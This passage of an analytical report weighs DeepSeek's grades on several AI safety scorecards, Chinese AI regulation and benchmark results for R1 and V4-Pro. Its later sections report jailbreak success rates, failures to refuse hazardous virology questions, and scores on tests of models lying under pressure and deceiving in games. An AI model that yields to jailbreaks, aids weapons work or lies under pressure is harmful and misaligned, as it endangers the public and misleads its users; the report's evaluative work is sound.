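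(0.21 × 2) + (0.14 × 8) = 0.42 + 1.12 = 1.54

The published score is 1% rather than 2%, probably because the category scores are rounded. DeepSeek got 2% for scheming, the same as OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. Its 8% for research may reflect DeepSeek's open weights, because this category also rewards giving outside researchers deep access to models.

DeepSeek came last with 1%, but the large gap is between the top three companies and everyone else. Meta also scored zero in four of the categories where DeepSeek did, and almost all of its four-point lead over DeepSeek comes from safety research. xAI's lead comes mainly from sharing information about risks. DeepSeek's score is better read as placing it in the bottom group than as proof that it does less than xAI or Microsoft.

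On the site, Stein-Perlman calls his scores and weights "largely judgment calls". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he describes the scorecard as mostly a collection of information, though he thinks its numbers are better than any available substitute.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute also used his tracker of safety research as evidence for the Index's Existential Safety domain. It used the tracker again in 2026, adding newer research and companies he hadn't covered. A low mark for research on both scorecards therefore rests partly on the same evidence.

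AI Lab Watch is of little use for judging DeepSeek's recent conduct because, according to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated the site on 15 September 2025, before DeepSeek released V3.2 or V4.

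## The Foundation Model Transparency Index's count of what DeepSeek publishes

SaferAI had no DeepSeek framework to score, and AI Lab Watch gave the company 1%. DeepSeek did much better on the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, scoring 32 out of 100, one point more than Meta and more than twice xAI's score. But only two of its points came from the 22 indicators that deal most directly with safety.

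### How the points add up

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the third edition since 2023. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators about its flagship model. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model (such as data, computing power and money), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company deals with problems afterwards.

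Each indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit, so disclosing a whistleblowing policy adds as much to the total score as disclosing how much water was used in training.

In April 2025, the team asked 23 companies to write reports covering every indicator. Seven did, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. That was 30%, down from 74% a year earlier, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team wrote the reports itself for six other companies, including DeepSeek, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba. It searched their websites, papers, model cards and regulatory filings, and a Chinese speaker on the team covered documents that were not in English. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 ran a parallel search, and the researchers checked its findings.

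Two team members scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores (13 companies on 100 indicators) and settled the rest by discussion. The team then sent every company its draft scores and gave it a week for a first reply. Many companies contested their scores by email and in meetings, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points during this stage.

DeepSeek did not submit its own report but responded to its draft scores. The team assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, which for DeepSeek was R1. DeepSeek scored 32 points, placing it eighth of the 13 companies and below the average of 40.69. IBM came first with 95.

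### Where DeepSeek's 32 points came from

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the evidence, the score and the reason for every indicator. Sorted by subject, the main groups come out like this:

| Subject | DeepSeek's points |
|---|---|
| Risks and risk evaluations | 1 of 5 |
| Mitigations built into the model | 1 of 5 |
| Monitoring and incident reporting after release | 0 of 7 |
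| Safeguards in products and for outside developers | 0 of 5 |
| **Safety subjects together** | **2 of 22** |
| Training data | 5 of 20 |
| Computing power | 4 of 9 |
| Model properties | 3 of 4 |
| **Technical subjects together** | **12 of 33** |

DeepSeek earned its other 18 points across 45 indicators covering topics such as release, terms of use and capabilities. Three of those 45 also concern safety: whether the company discloses risk thresholds, a body that reviews models before release, and a whistleblowing policy. DeepSeek scored zero on all three.

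DeepSeek earned one of its two safety points for listing the risks it considers. The evidence includes a policy page that names hallucination, privacy, copyright, data security, harmful content, bias and discrimination, but not biological weapons. DeepSeek earned the other point for describing a mitigation. Its paper on R1 describes a late stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for good answers. This stage aimed to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

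Two neighbouring indicators show the imbalance. Both require a company to test its model before release and publish the results at the same time as the model, one for capabilities and the other for risks. DeepSeek earned the capabilities point by publishing scores on a long list of benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. It scored zero on the risks indicator, where the evidence entry is "Not disclosed". The safety tests in DeepSeek's later *Nature* paper on R1 came out too late to earn this point.

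DeepSeek also scored zero on some subjects where it had published something. For security incidents, the team found a "report a vulnerability" button on the company's website that led to an email address. To earn the point, DeepSeek also needed to explain how quickly it would respond and when, if ever, it would disclose the results. The scorers wrote, "No information provided about the policy governing vulnerability reports." The same button did not earn DeepSeek the point for reporting misuse.

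The scorers were strict on technical subjects too. DeepSeek had published training costs of $5.576 million for V3, the model underlying R1, and $294,000 for the further training that produced R1. It still got zero for model cost because these figures covered computing but not other expenses, such as staff. Of the 13 companies, only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, earned that point.

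Other points look generous. DeepSeek got one for disclosing R1's system prompt because its API documentation includes the line "You are a helpful assistant." This looks more like a placeholder in a code sample than the instructions DeepSeek gives its own chatbot. The Future of Life Institute had found that DeepSeek did not disclose those instructions. DeepSeek also got a point for having a roadmap because it had promised "multimodal support and other cutting-edge features" in an earlier announcement. Scoring a few such points differently could easily reverse DeepSeek's one-point lead over Meta.

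### Why open weights reveal little about safety

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary, distinguishes open weights from transparency, which requires a company to tell the public a lot about its practices. A company that gives away its best model and explains in detail how it built it can seem unusually transparent without meeting that standard.

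DeepSeek earned one point directly for releasing R1's weights. The files released with them helped it earn others, because they let outsiders reconstruct the model's architecture. Someone who downloads R1 can confirm that it has 671 billion parameters and try any prompt on it, but the download doesn't show whether DeepSeek tested the model for help with weapons before release, what result would have stopped the release, or who would have made that decision.

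DeepSeek could have answered these questions in its technical papers, but they mostly explain how to build a capable model cheaply. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because good benchmark results attract customers, while evidence of risks could help someone sue. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations when they released their models, but only four published risk evaluations at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

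Commercial secrecy can discourage companies from disclosing technical facts. Google told the Index's team that disclosing its computing figures could help competitors work out its methods. DeepSeek had already published R1's weights, so it probably had less to lose by describing the model.

Developers with open flagship models averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the rest. Most of that lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, which scored 95 and 66. The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged about 30.

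Open weights also let outside researchers run their own safety tests, a benefit these points barely reflect. But researchers can run those tests only after release, when it is too late to withdraw the model.

### Why DeepSeek ranks higher here than in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index covered eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud (Cumming, 2025). DeepSeek's D put it seventh, ahead of only Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai did not respond to the Stanford team and has no transparency score. Among the seven companies on both lists, DeepSeek came sixth for safety practices and fourth for transparency.

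The table shows how those seven did on the safety and technical indicators. The technical column leaves out three data-processing indicators, which are missing from the published breakdown by company.

| Company | Total of 100 | Safety, of 22 | Technical, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 16 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 11 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 17 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 10 |
| Meta | 31 | 7 | 10 |
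| Alibaba | 26 | 2 | 7 |
| xAI | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of all 13 | 40.69 | 10.2 | 8.3 |

OpenAI and DeepSeek are only three points apart overall, but they earned their points mostly in different areas. OpenAI had 17 of the 22 safety points and one technical point, while DeepSeek had two safety points and tied with Meta for the most technical points of the seven companies.

DeepSeek ranks better in the Transparency Index mostly because that index gives credit for disclosures that the AI Safety Index doesn't count, such as how many chips trained a model or how large its training set was. On the Transparency Index's 22 safety indicators alone, DeepSeek falls from fourth to joint last with Alibaba and xAI, which is close to its place in the AI Safety Index. The Transparency Index therefore gives little reason to think the Future of Life Institute's panel overlooked a large body of published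 safety work.

xAI moved the other way, from fourth in the AI Safety Index to last of the seven for transparency. Safety frameworks make up a sixth of a company's grade in the AI Safety Index, and xAI had one. In the Transparency Index, a framework's danger thresholds can earn only a single point, and xAI did not get it.

### What a point does and doesn't measure

A company gets a point for disclosing something, whether or not its practice is good. A company that published a risk evaluation in which its model failed 90% of the tests would get the same point as one whose model failed 2%.

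A company can earn points by disclosing that it lacks a safety practice. Stanford CRFM gives the bug bounty point to any company that discloses it has no bug bounty, and similar rules apply to outside testing before release, safeguards in the company's own products and several other subjects. Judging by the scoring notes and sample answers, 15 of the 20 safety indicators on which DeepSeek scored zero work this way. For three of the 15, DeepSeek would have to say that it does not mitigate risk, which would be untrue because it trained R1 to be less harmful. If it could truthfully say that it lacks the practices covered by the other 12, publishing this on a single web page would raise its total from 32 to 44, above Google's, without any new tests or safeguards.

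Such admissions would still be useful, because outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek has no outside testers or simply hasn't named them. A plain statement would settle the question, and the company would be accountable for it. But because such admissions can earn points, a high score on these 22 indicators doesn't prove careful work.

DeepSeek got zero on one of the 12 for not disclosing how it prevents theft of R1's weights. That requirement makes little sense for DeepSeek because anyone can download the weights for free.

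In at least one case, the scorers may also have judged a policy instead of whether DeepSeek disclosed it. The "safe harbor" indicator covers whether a company promises not to take legal action against outsiders who test its models in good faith. A company can earn the point by clearly stating that it offers no such protection. DeepSeek's terms forbid people to probe its systems for vulnerabilities without permission, and the scorers gave it zero because the terms rule out that research. They seem to have been objecting to the policy rather than finding that DeepSeek had hidden it, though the terms don't directly address good-faith research on AI models.

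DeepSeek probably lost some points by choosing not to write a report. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high on average as those that didn't, partly because they could include facts they had never published. Companies willing to write a report may also be more open in general. The difference was largest for data, computing power and other resources used to build the model. On 59% of those indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored at all, compared with 17% of the indicators on the model and 22% of those on its use. A report from DeepSeek might therefore have added more technical points than safety points. Anthropic didn't write one either, though it later engaged extensively with the index's team, and it got 16 of the 22 safety points.

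The scores are also out of date for DeepSeek's newer models. DeepSeek received one of its zeros for offering outside developers no protection against attacks such as jailbreaks. The sample answer for that indicator describes an optional API setting that filters prompts and outputs. DeepSeek introduced a similar setting in November 2026, so it would probably earn that point today.

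## What DeepSeek has disclosed, and whether the ratings are fair to a Chinese company

DeepSeek has publicly done more about safety than its grades might suggest. It has signed an industry pledge, reported safety tests in a scientific journal and contributed to national standards. But little of what it has published concerns weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, the main dangers in the AI Safety Index's Risk Assessment domain. Chinese law partly explains this gap. It is also the basis for the main complaint about the scorecards, that they judge a Chinese company by Western habits.

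### DeepSeek's record since December 2024

A month before it released R1, DeepSeek signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge by Chinese companies. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, counts sixteen other signatories. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced the pledge, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the work on it. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the pledge's main subjects as safety teams, rigorous model testing, protection of data and infrastructure, transparency and safety research.

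Singer, who studies Chinese AI governance at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, finds that the Chinese pledge strongly resembles the Seoul commitments of May 2024. Companies that sign either one promise red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to look for severe threats, and openness about the risks of frontier models. The main difference is that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines, so a company that signs them agrees to say which dangers would be intolerable and what it will do if a model reaches them. The Chinese pledge has more on securing data and infrastructure, and it includes a line on precautions for open-source models, which is directly relevant to DeepSeek. A company could therefore keep the whole Chinese pledge without having what SaferAI or the Index would count as a safety framework.

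If the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave DeepSeek any credit in 2026 for signing safety commitments, it was probably for the pledge. One reviewer called such commitments "generic and used only as a reference".

After signing the pledge, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a technical report that contained no safety evaluations. Either the company had not yet done the testing for severe threats that it had just promised, or it had done the testing and was less open about the results than the pledge implied. In July 2025, CAICT reportedly collected accounts from DeepSeek and other signatories of how they were carrying out the pledge, but these would be self-reported.

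That same month, CAICT and several partners released the China AI Safety Commitments Framework. It adds international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks to the 2024 text, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025), a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home. CAICT also said it would work with signatories on disclosure and on testing whether they keep their promises. DeepSeek's signature on the 2024 pledge doesn't commit it to the new clause on frontier risks.

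DeepSeek disclosed more about R1's safety in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with a safety report in its supplement. DeepSeek tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and on its own questions, including some in dozens of languages and some rewritten as jailbreaks, and compared it with other companies' models. It concluded that R1 alone was moderately safe, about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that it was safer when combined with the risk control system in DeepSeek's own service. Downloaded copies of R1 don't include that system.

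DeepSeek is fairly frank in the paper about R1's weaknesses. It admits that jailbreaks can make the model produce dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that R1's stronger reasoning can make those plans more workable. It also acknowledges that users can weaken a public model's protections by training it further.

These are the company's own results, and peer reviewers usually check the description of an experiment without repeating it. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for the Index's December 2025 edition until 8 November, seven weeks after the paper came out, but its staff still entered "Not Mentioned" for R1 under biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, automated AI research and scheming. That may be because the paper's tests measured refusals rather than dangerous capabilities.

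Also in September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said the company had run internal evaluations of its models' frontier risks. This suggests that DeepSeek had tested for more than it published, though the claim did not come from a company statement. The newspaper added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, don't announce the findings of such evaluations.

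If the source is right, DeepSeek's zero for Risk Assessment in July 2025 may have been due more to secrecy about its tests than to a lack of testing, but outsiders still couldn't judge the tests.

DeepSeek has also posted a notice about how its models work and how it trains them, and Stanford CRFM quotes it at length in its transparency report on the company. In the notice, DeepSeek says it uses public internet material and licensed data. It says it removes as much personal information as it can, filters out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible infringements, and uses algorithms and manual review to reduce bias. The notice earned DeepSeek two points on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, for naming its data-processing methods and for explaining their purpose. These passages describe training data, so they don't help outsiders judge how the finished model could be misused.

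The company's work on national standards is harder to assess because the evidence is second-hand. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited DeepSeek with contributing to standards on frontier risks and noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about them. Five months earlier, the institute's staff had recorded that the company and its leaders did not discuss extreme risks. Reviewers commended the standards work under Information Sharing, so it probably helped DeepSeek's December grade. The institute's July 2026 scorecard lists no new progress by DeepSeek.

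The Index's two later editions did not examine whether DeepSeek had evaluated V3.2 for dangerous capabilities. The December 2025 edition assessed R1 as the company's flagship, although DeepSeek had released V3.1 in August, and its evidence cutoff was three weeks before V3.2 came out. The next edition assessed V4. For that model, the staff again entered "Not Mentioned" for biological and chemical risks and for cyberattacks. Those entries are based on the institute's reading of DeepSeek's documents, and they match its entries for Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Z.ai did only slightly better. It had published GLM-5's score on a public test of finding software vulnerabilities, but the staff noted that it had not done so as part of a risk assessment.

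### What Chinese law requires of a chatbot

DeepSeek can't simply put a chatbot online in China and wait for complaints. The Future of Life Institute summarised the Chinese rules for its reviewers, and the main duties on a company that offers a chatbot to the public are these:

- *Security assessment.* The company must have the service assessed before launch. The government's 2023 interim measures on generative AI create this duty, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, supplies the method.
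- *Algorithm filing.* The company must file its algorithm with the authorities. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also has provincial offices.
- *Content labelling.* The company must mark what the AI generates, both with a label that users can see and with a hidden marker.
- *Incident reporting.* The company must report safety incidents to the authorities.

Chinese rules also require companies to keep records of where their training data came from, and they cover which requests a model should refuse.

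The national standard on security assessments is formally voluntary, but regulators refer to it when they decide whether a company has met its legal duties, so a company that ignores it risks failing the assessment. Penalties under the binding rules include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service, removal from app stores and, in some cases, prison.

Much of what the Chinese authorities mean by safety is control of content. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) describes a version of R1 that Huawei built with Zhejiang University to meet the government's standards. They designed it to avoid toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to illegal behaviour. DeepSeek did not make this version, so it is not evidence of DeepSeek's own work, but it shows what a Chinese developer might try to fix before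 calling a model safe. Some of these aims overlap with Western refusal tests, but a model that refuses to discuss politics can still help with a cyberattack.

### Which severe risks the rules cover

The Future of Life Institute found that no binding national rule or finished national standard in China explicitly addresses frontier risks. Other documents mention these risks but don't require DeepSeek to act.

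| Document | Status in June 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| National rules on generative AI | Binding | No explicit treatment of frontier risks |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Voluntary, but regulators use it to judge compliance | No explicit treatment of frontier risks |
| Shenzhen's 2022 AI regulations | Binding locally, but not on DeepSeek's R1 | Assessment of "high-risk" applications, without saying which risks |
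| Shanghai's draft standard on testing large models | Draft | Names malware, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and self-improvement |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance | Names weapons knowledge and loss of control, and recommends regular testing |

The Shanghai draft lists all these dangerous capabilities in one article, but the article that sets out what to evaluate covers only help with cyberattacks, such as writing malicious code, cracking passwords and composing phishing emails. A company could follow that article without checking whether its model helps to make a pathogen.

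The governance framework goes further, calling for attention to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and for developers to test regularly whether their models might escape human control. The institute sees this as a sign that the government intends to write national standards on frontier risks soon. The framework is only guidance for now, so a company that ignores it risks losing official goodwill but not its licence.

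Specialists on Chinese policy give reasons to expect China's approach to AI safety to become either looser or stricter. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that growth and the spread of AI had taken priority in China since the release of R1. Singer thinks similar economic motives may explain why the 2024 pledge has no red lines, since strict limits could have looked like overregulation when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. But he also points out that the industry alliance behind the pledge made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that formed the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The pledge's new clause on frontier risks could also become the basis for law.

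### The case that the scorecards are biased

Raters looking for public documents will find more of them in countries where governments have left safety largely to voluntary promises. American and British developers publish frameworks and model cards partly to show that they can govern themselves. A Chinese developer must first satisfy a regulator that can shut down its service, and it has less to gain from persuading foreign readers. The Future of Life Institute accepts that this may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary commitments. It has called its method rather Western-centric and told reviewers that comparing the two countries fairly was "challenging".

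Some of the Index's indicators add to the problem. Under Information Sharing, the institute checks whether a company reports to a G7 process on AI and has signed the European Union's code of practice and the Seoul commitments. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU, and the Index has no matching indicator for the Chinese pledge that DeepSeek signed. SaferAI likewise rated only companies that had made the Seoul commitments. The Transparency Index gives no points for a report that only a regulator reads.

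One could also argue that China's legal duties are worth more than Western companies' voluntary promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, while a Chinese company that stops labelling its output can be fined. The institute told reviewers it was not obvious whether companies were more likely to follow their own commitments, as in the United States, or draft rules not yet in force, as in China.

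I think this objection is strongest for harms that Chinese law actually covers.

DeepSeek faces enforceable labelling and incident-reporting duties that many of its Western competitors do not, so a scorecard that ignored these duties would understate how accountable it is.

### What the institute changed

The December 2025 edition tried to correct for this. The institute's staff gave reviewers an account of Chinese law for each domain, from binding statutes to drafts and policy guidance. The institute also added Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, to the panel. Reviewers commended Chinese labelling and incident-reporting rules, which the institute said gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators.

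The scores from that edition allow a rough check on the objection. If the Index punishes DeepSeek mainly for not following Western norms of disclosure, Information Sharing should be among its worst domains. It was its best, at 1.74. Without that domain, DeepSeek's overall score would have been lower. Its scores for Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety and governance, in that order, give:

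(1.00 + 1.67 + 0.55 + 0 + 1.14) ÷ 5 = 4.36 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.87, a D- instead of a D

This suggests that the indicators most obviously tied to Western institutions did not hold down DeepSeek's rating that December. Other domains could still be unfair to the company, because Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks also depend on what a company publishes.

The 2026 results also make simple national bias an unlikely explanation. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both finished above xAI, an American company, and Mistral, a French one, came last. The panel that gave DeepSeek its F still included Zeng and still had the account of Chinese law. The institute wrote that DeepSeek's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment", which implies that Chinese law had raised its grade. But it used the same words for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so this was more a comment on Chinese companies in general than a finding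 about DeepSeek.

### Where the objection falls short

Chinese security assessments go to the authorities and are not made public. To give DeepSeek full credit for its assessment, an outside reviewer would have to assume it was thorough. The reviewer would not assume this for a Western company that claimed to have tested a model in secret.

The contrast between Chinese legal requirements and Western voluntary promises is weakening, because some Western disclosure is now a legal duty too. For the 2026 edition, the institute also gave reviewers a summary of American state laws. When large developers release a new frontier model, California's SB 53 requires them to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, along with the results and the extent of any outside involvement. The remaining difference is that California makes companies report to the public, while the Chinese system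 has them report mainly to the state.

Even a reviewer who could read DeepSeek's filings might learn little about these risks. The binding rules don't explicitly cover biological weapons, automated AI research or scheming, so DeepSeek could pass its security assessment without testing for any of them. This is the most serious problem for the objection, because it applies no matter how much weight one gives to Chinese law.

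Z.ai works under the same national rules as DeepSeek and has been more open, so Chinese law evidently doesn't prevent this kind of openness. Z.ai answered the institute's survey for all three editions in which DeepSeek appeared, while DeepSeek answered none of them. Z.ai had also signed the Seoul commitments, and the UK government quoted its chief executive, Peng Zhang, in the announcement. By December 2025 it was letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship, which the institute said no other company on the Index allowed.

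DeepSeek may, however, have had less freedom than Z.ai to answer a foreign campaign group's questions, because it became a symbol of Chinese technology after R1 and Beijing has reportedly limited its contact with the media. Despite its openness, Z.ai got a D- overall in 2026, with an F for Risk Assessment.

The 2026 reviewers criticized DeepSeek most harshly for leaving the most extreme risks to the government. They wrote that deferring entirely to official guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for controlling highly advanced AI. The criticism is fair if DeepSeek is in fact doing this, since the guidance available to it sets no binding requirements on loss of control. But the institute criticized all three Chinese companies in identical words.

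DeepSeek could settle part of this dispute without adopting any Western framework. Chinese law already requires it to produce a security assessment for the authorities. If the authorities allowed it to publish even a summary, reviewers could see which risks it had tested for and give it credit for that work.

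## Tests of how DeepSeek's models behave

DeepSeek publishes little about how people could misuse its models, but it gives the models away, so outsiders can test them. R1 refused only about half of the harmful requests in one large set. V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, refuses far more of them, but testers who try to get past its refusals still succeed almost every time.

### The results behind the July 2025 grade

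The Future of Life Institute's panel had R1's results on three broad *benchmarks* when it first graded DeepSeek. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many models and mark the same way.

- *HELM Safety*, from Stanford, averages five tests into a score from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. HarmBench measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam measure how it handles dangerous or hostile prompts, and BBQ checks for social bias. XSTest checks that a model refuses unsafe requests without also refusing harmless ones.
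- *AIR-Bench*, also run by Stanford, has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories based on government regulations and company policies. The score is the share of requests that the model appropriately refuses.
- *TrustLLM* uses more than 30 datasets to score truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics, again from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | R1 | OpenAI o3 | Claude | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok 3 Beta |
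|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench part of HELM | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| TrustLLM | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The Claude model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIR-Bench and Claude 4 Opus on the others.

R1 scored a respectable 0.87 overall on HELM Safety but did badly on one of its five tests. It scored 0.47 on HarmBench, compared with 0.95 or more on each of the other four. HarmBench accounts for almost the whole gap between R1's overall score and o3's.

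The models differ more on AIR-Bench. R1 did worst in the benchmark's category of system and operational risks, which includes cybersecurity. It appropriately refused only 28% of requests in that category, compared with 80% for o3.

TrustLLM is of little use for ranking these companies, because all seven models the institute listed, including one from Z.ai, scored between 0.60 and 0.64. R1 tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safety is only one of the six qualities it scores, so a model can make up for poor refusals with good answers on ethics, where R1 scored 0.89.

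Grok 3 Beta did slightly worse than DeepSeek's R1 on both HELM Safety and AIR-Bench. In mid-2025, DeepSeek and xAI were therefore the two lowest-scoring developers in the table on refusals, some way behind Meta and Google.

The panel also had an older and more famous result, from a test that researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published on 31 January 2025. They measured how easily automated jailbreaks got past several models' refusals, using 50 HarmBench prompts on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that the jailbreaks worked on R1 for all 50 prompts.

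| Model | Attack success rate | Prompts out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | 26% | 13 |

R1 and Meta's model were only two prompts apart, too small a difference to rank them, although R1's 100% made headlines. OpenAI's two models were 30 prompts apart, so the results depended as much on the model as on the company. The test is strong evidence that R1's refusals were weak in January 2025, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek was much worse than every Western developer.

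### The same benchmarks in later editions

The institute used all three benchmarks again in December 2025 and July 2026. It dropped the Cisco test and added a set of six tests collected by the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit. A lower score is better on that set.

| Benchmark | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model tested | R1 | R1 | V4-Pro |
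| HELM Safety | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| TrustLLM | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Center for AI Safety set (lower is better) | Not used | 62.9 | 60.2 |

The model was still R1 in December, and its five HELM scores were the same as in July, so none of the December changes is evidence that DeepSeek's models had become safer or more dangerous.

DeepSeek's apparent fall on AIR-Bench comes mostly from how the scores were averaged. In the Future of Life Institute's December figures, every company's overall score is the plain average of its scores in the four risk areas. The July scores were evidently averaged differently, because Llama 4 Maverick got the same four scores in both editions but its overall score rose from 0.69 to 0.71. A plain average of R1's July scores would have been 0.49, almost the same as its 0.48 in December. The panel still raised DeepSeek's grade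 for Current Harms to a D+ in December, so better benchmark results can't explain the higher grade.

The July 2026 results do reflect a new model. These are the Future of Life Institute's figures for V4-Pro and its competitors, with no entry for Meta because its results were not available:

| Benchmark | V4-Pro | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 | GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | Qwen3.6-Max (Alibaba) | Mistral Large |
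|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| HarmBench part of HELM | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| AIR-Bench | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| TrustLLM | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Center for AI Safety set (lower is better) | 60.2 | 34.8 | 42.3 | 57.7 | 47.1 | 54.5 | 56.3 | 69.3 |

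DeepSeek improved most on AIR-Bench. Its score for system and operational risks rose from 0.28 to 0.70, and its overall score was about the same as those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The improvement probably means DeepSeek trained V4 to refuse more. However, the benchmark dates from 2024, so a developer could also have trained a model on its questions or similar ones.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro had a lower average score on HELM Safety than R1 because it scored 0.49 on BBQ, the social bias test, down from R1's 0.97. V4-Pro did better on HarmBench, the part most relevant to misuse, scoring 0.68 to R1's 0.47.

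I doubt that V4-Pro is that much more biased than R1. HELM marks BBQ by exact match, so a model can lose points by wording a correct answer in an unexpected way. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on it, which is hard to believe of a leading model unless something went wrong with the format. Gemini's overall 0.87 is the average of its other four tests, so the institute or Stanford seems to have left out the zero, but V4-Pro's overall score includes its 0.49 on BBQ. Without BBQ, DeepSeek's overall score rises modestly, from 0.84 for R1 to 0.89 for V4-Pro, instead of falling.

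V4-Pro's lower TrustLLM score is weak evidence about DeepSeek in particular, because Google's and xAI's scores fell by about as much. The best score in the field also fell, from 0.64 to 0.62.

### The Center for AI Safety's six tests

The Center for AI Safety's set covers a wider range of behaviour than refusals:

| Test | What it measures | R1 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | How often attackers get an AI agent to misbehave | 90.1 | 90.9 |
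| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal part | Failure to refuse hazardous expert questions about viruses | 100 | 100 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | Gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy | 73.0 | 57.1 |
| MASK | How often the model lies under pressure | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Machiavelli | Deception in text-based games | 56.0 | 54.6 |
| TextQuests Harm | Wanton harm in text-based adventure games | 15.4 | 26.2 |

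DeepSeek's average score improved by less than three points from R1 to V4-Pro, almost entirely because V4-Pro was better calibrated. V4-Pro also lied less under pressure but did more harm in the adventure games, and those two changes nearly cancelled out.

Good calibration helps users tell when a model is guessing, so they can rely on it more safely, but it has little to do with whether the model will help an attacker. On the two tests closest to misuse, V4-Pro did no better than R1. V4-Pro refused none of the hazardous virology questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6-Max refused almost none. Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 each refused more than half.

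DeepSeek's average score improved slightly between R1 in December and V4-Pro in July, but other developers improved faster. R1 ranked fourth of eight models, ahead of Google's and Meta's, while V4-Pro ranked seventh of eight, ahead of only Mistral's.

### The American government's 2025 evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

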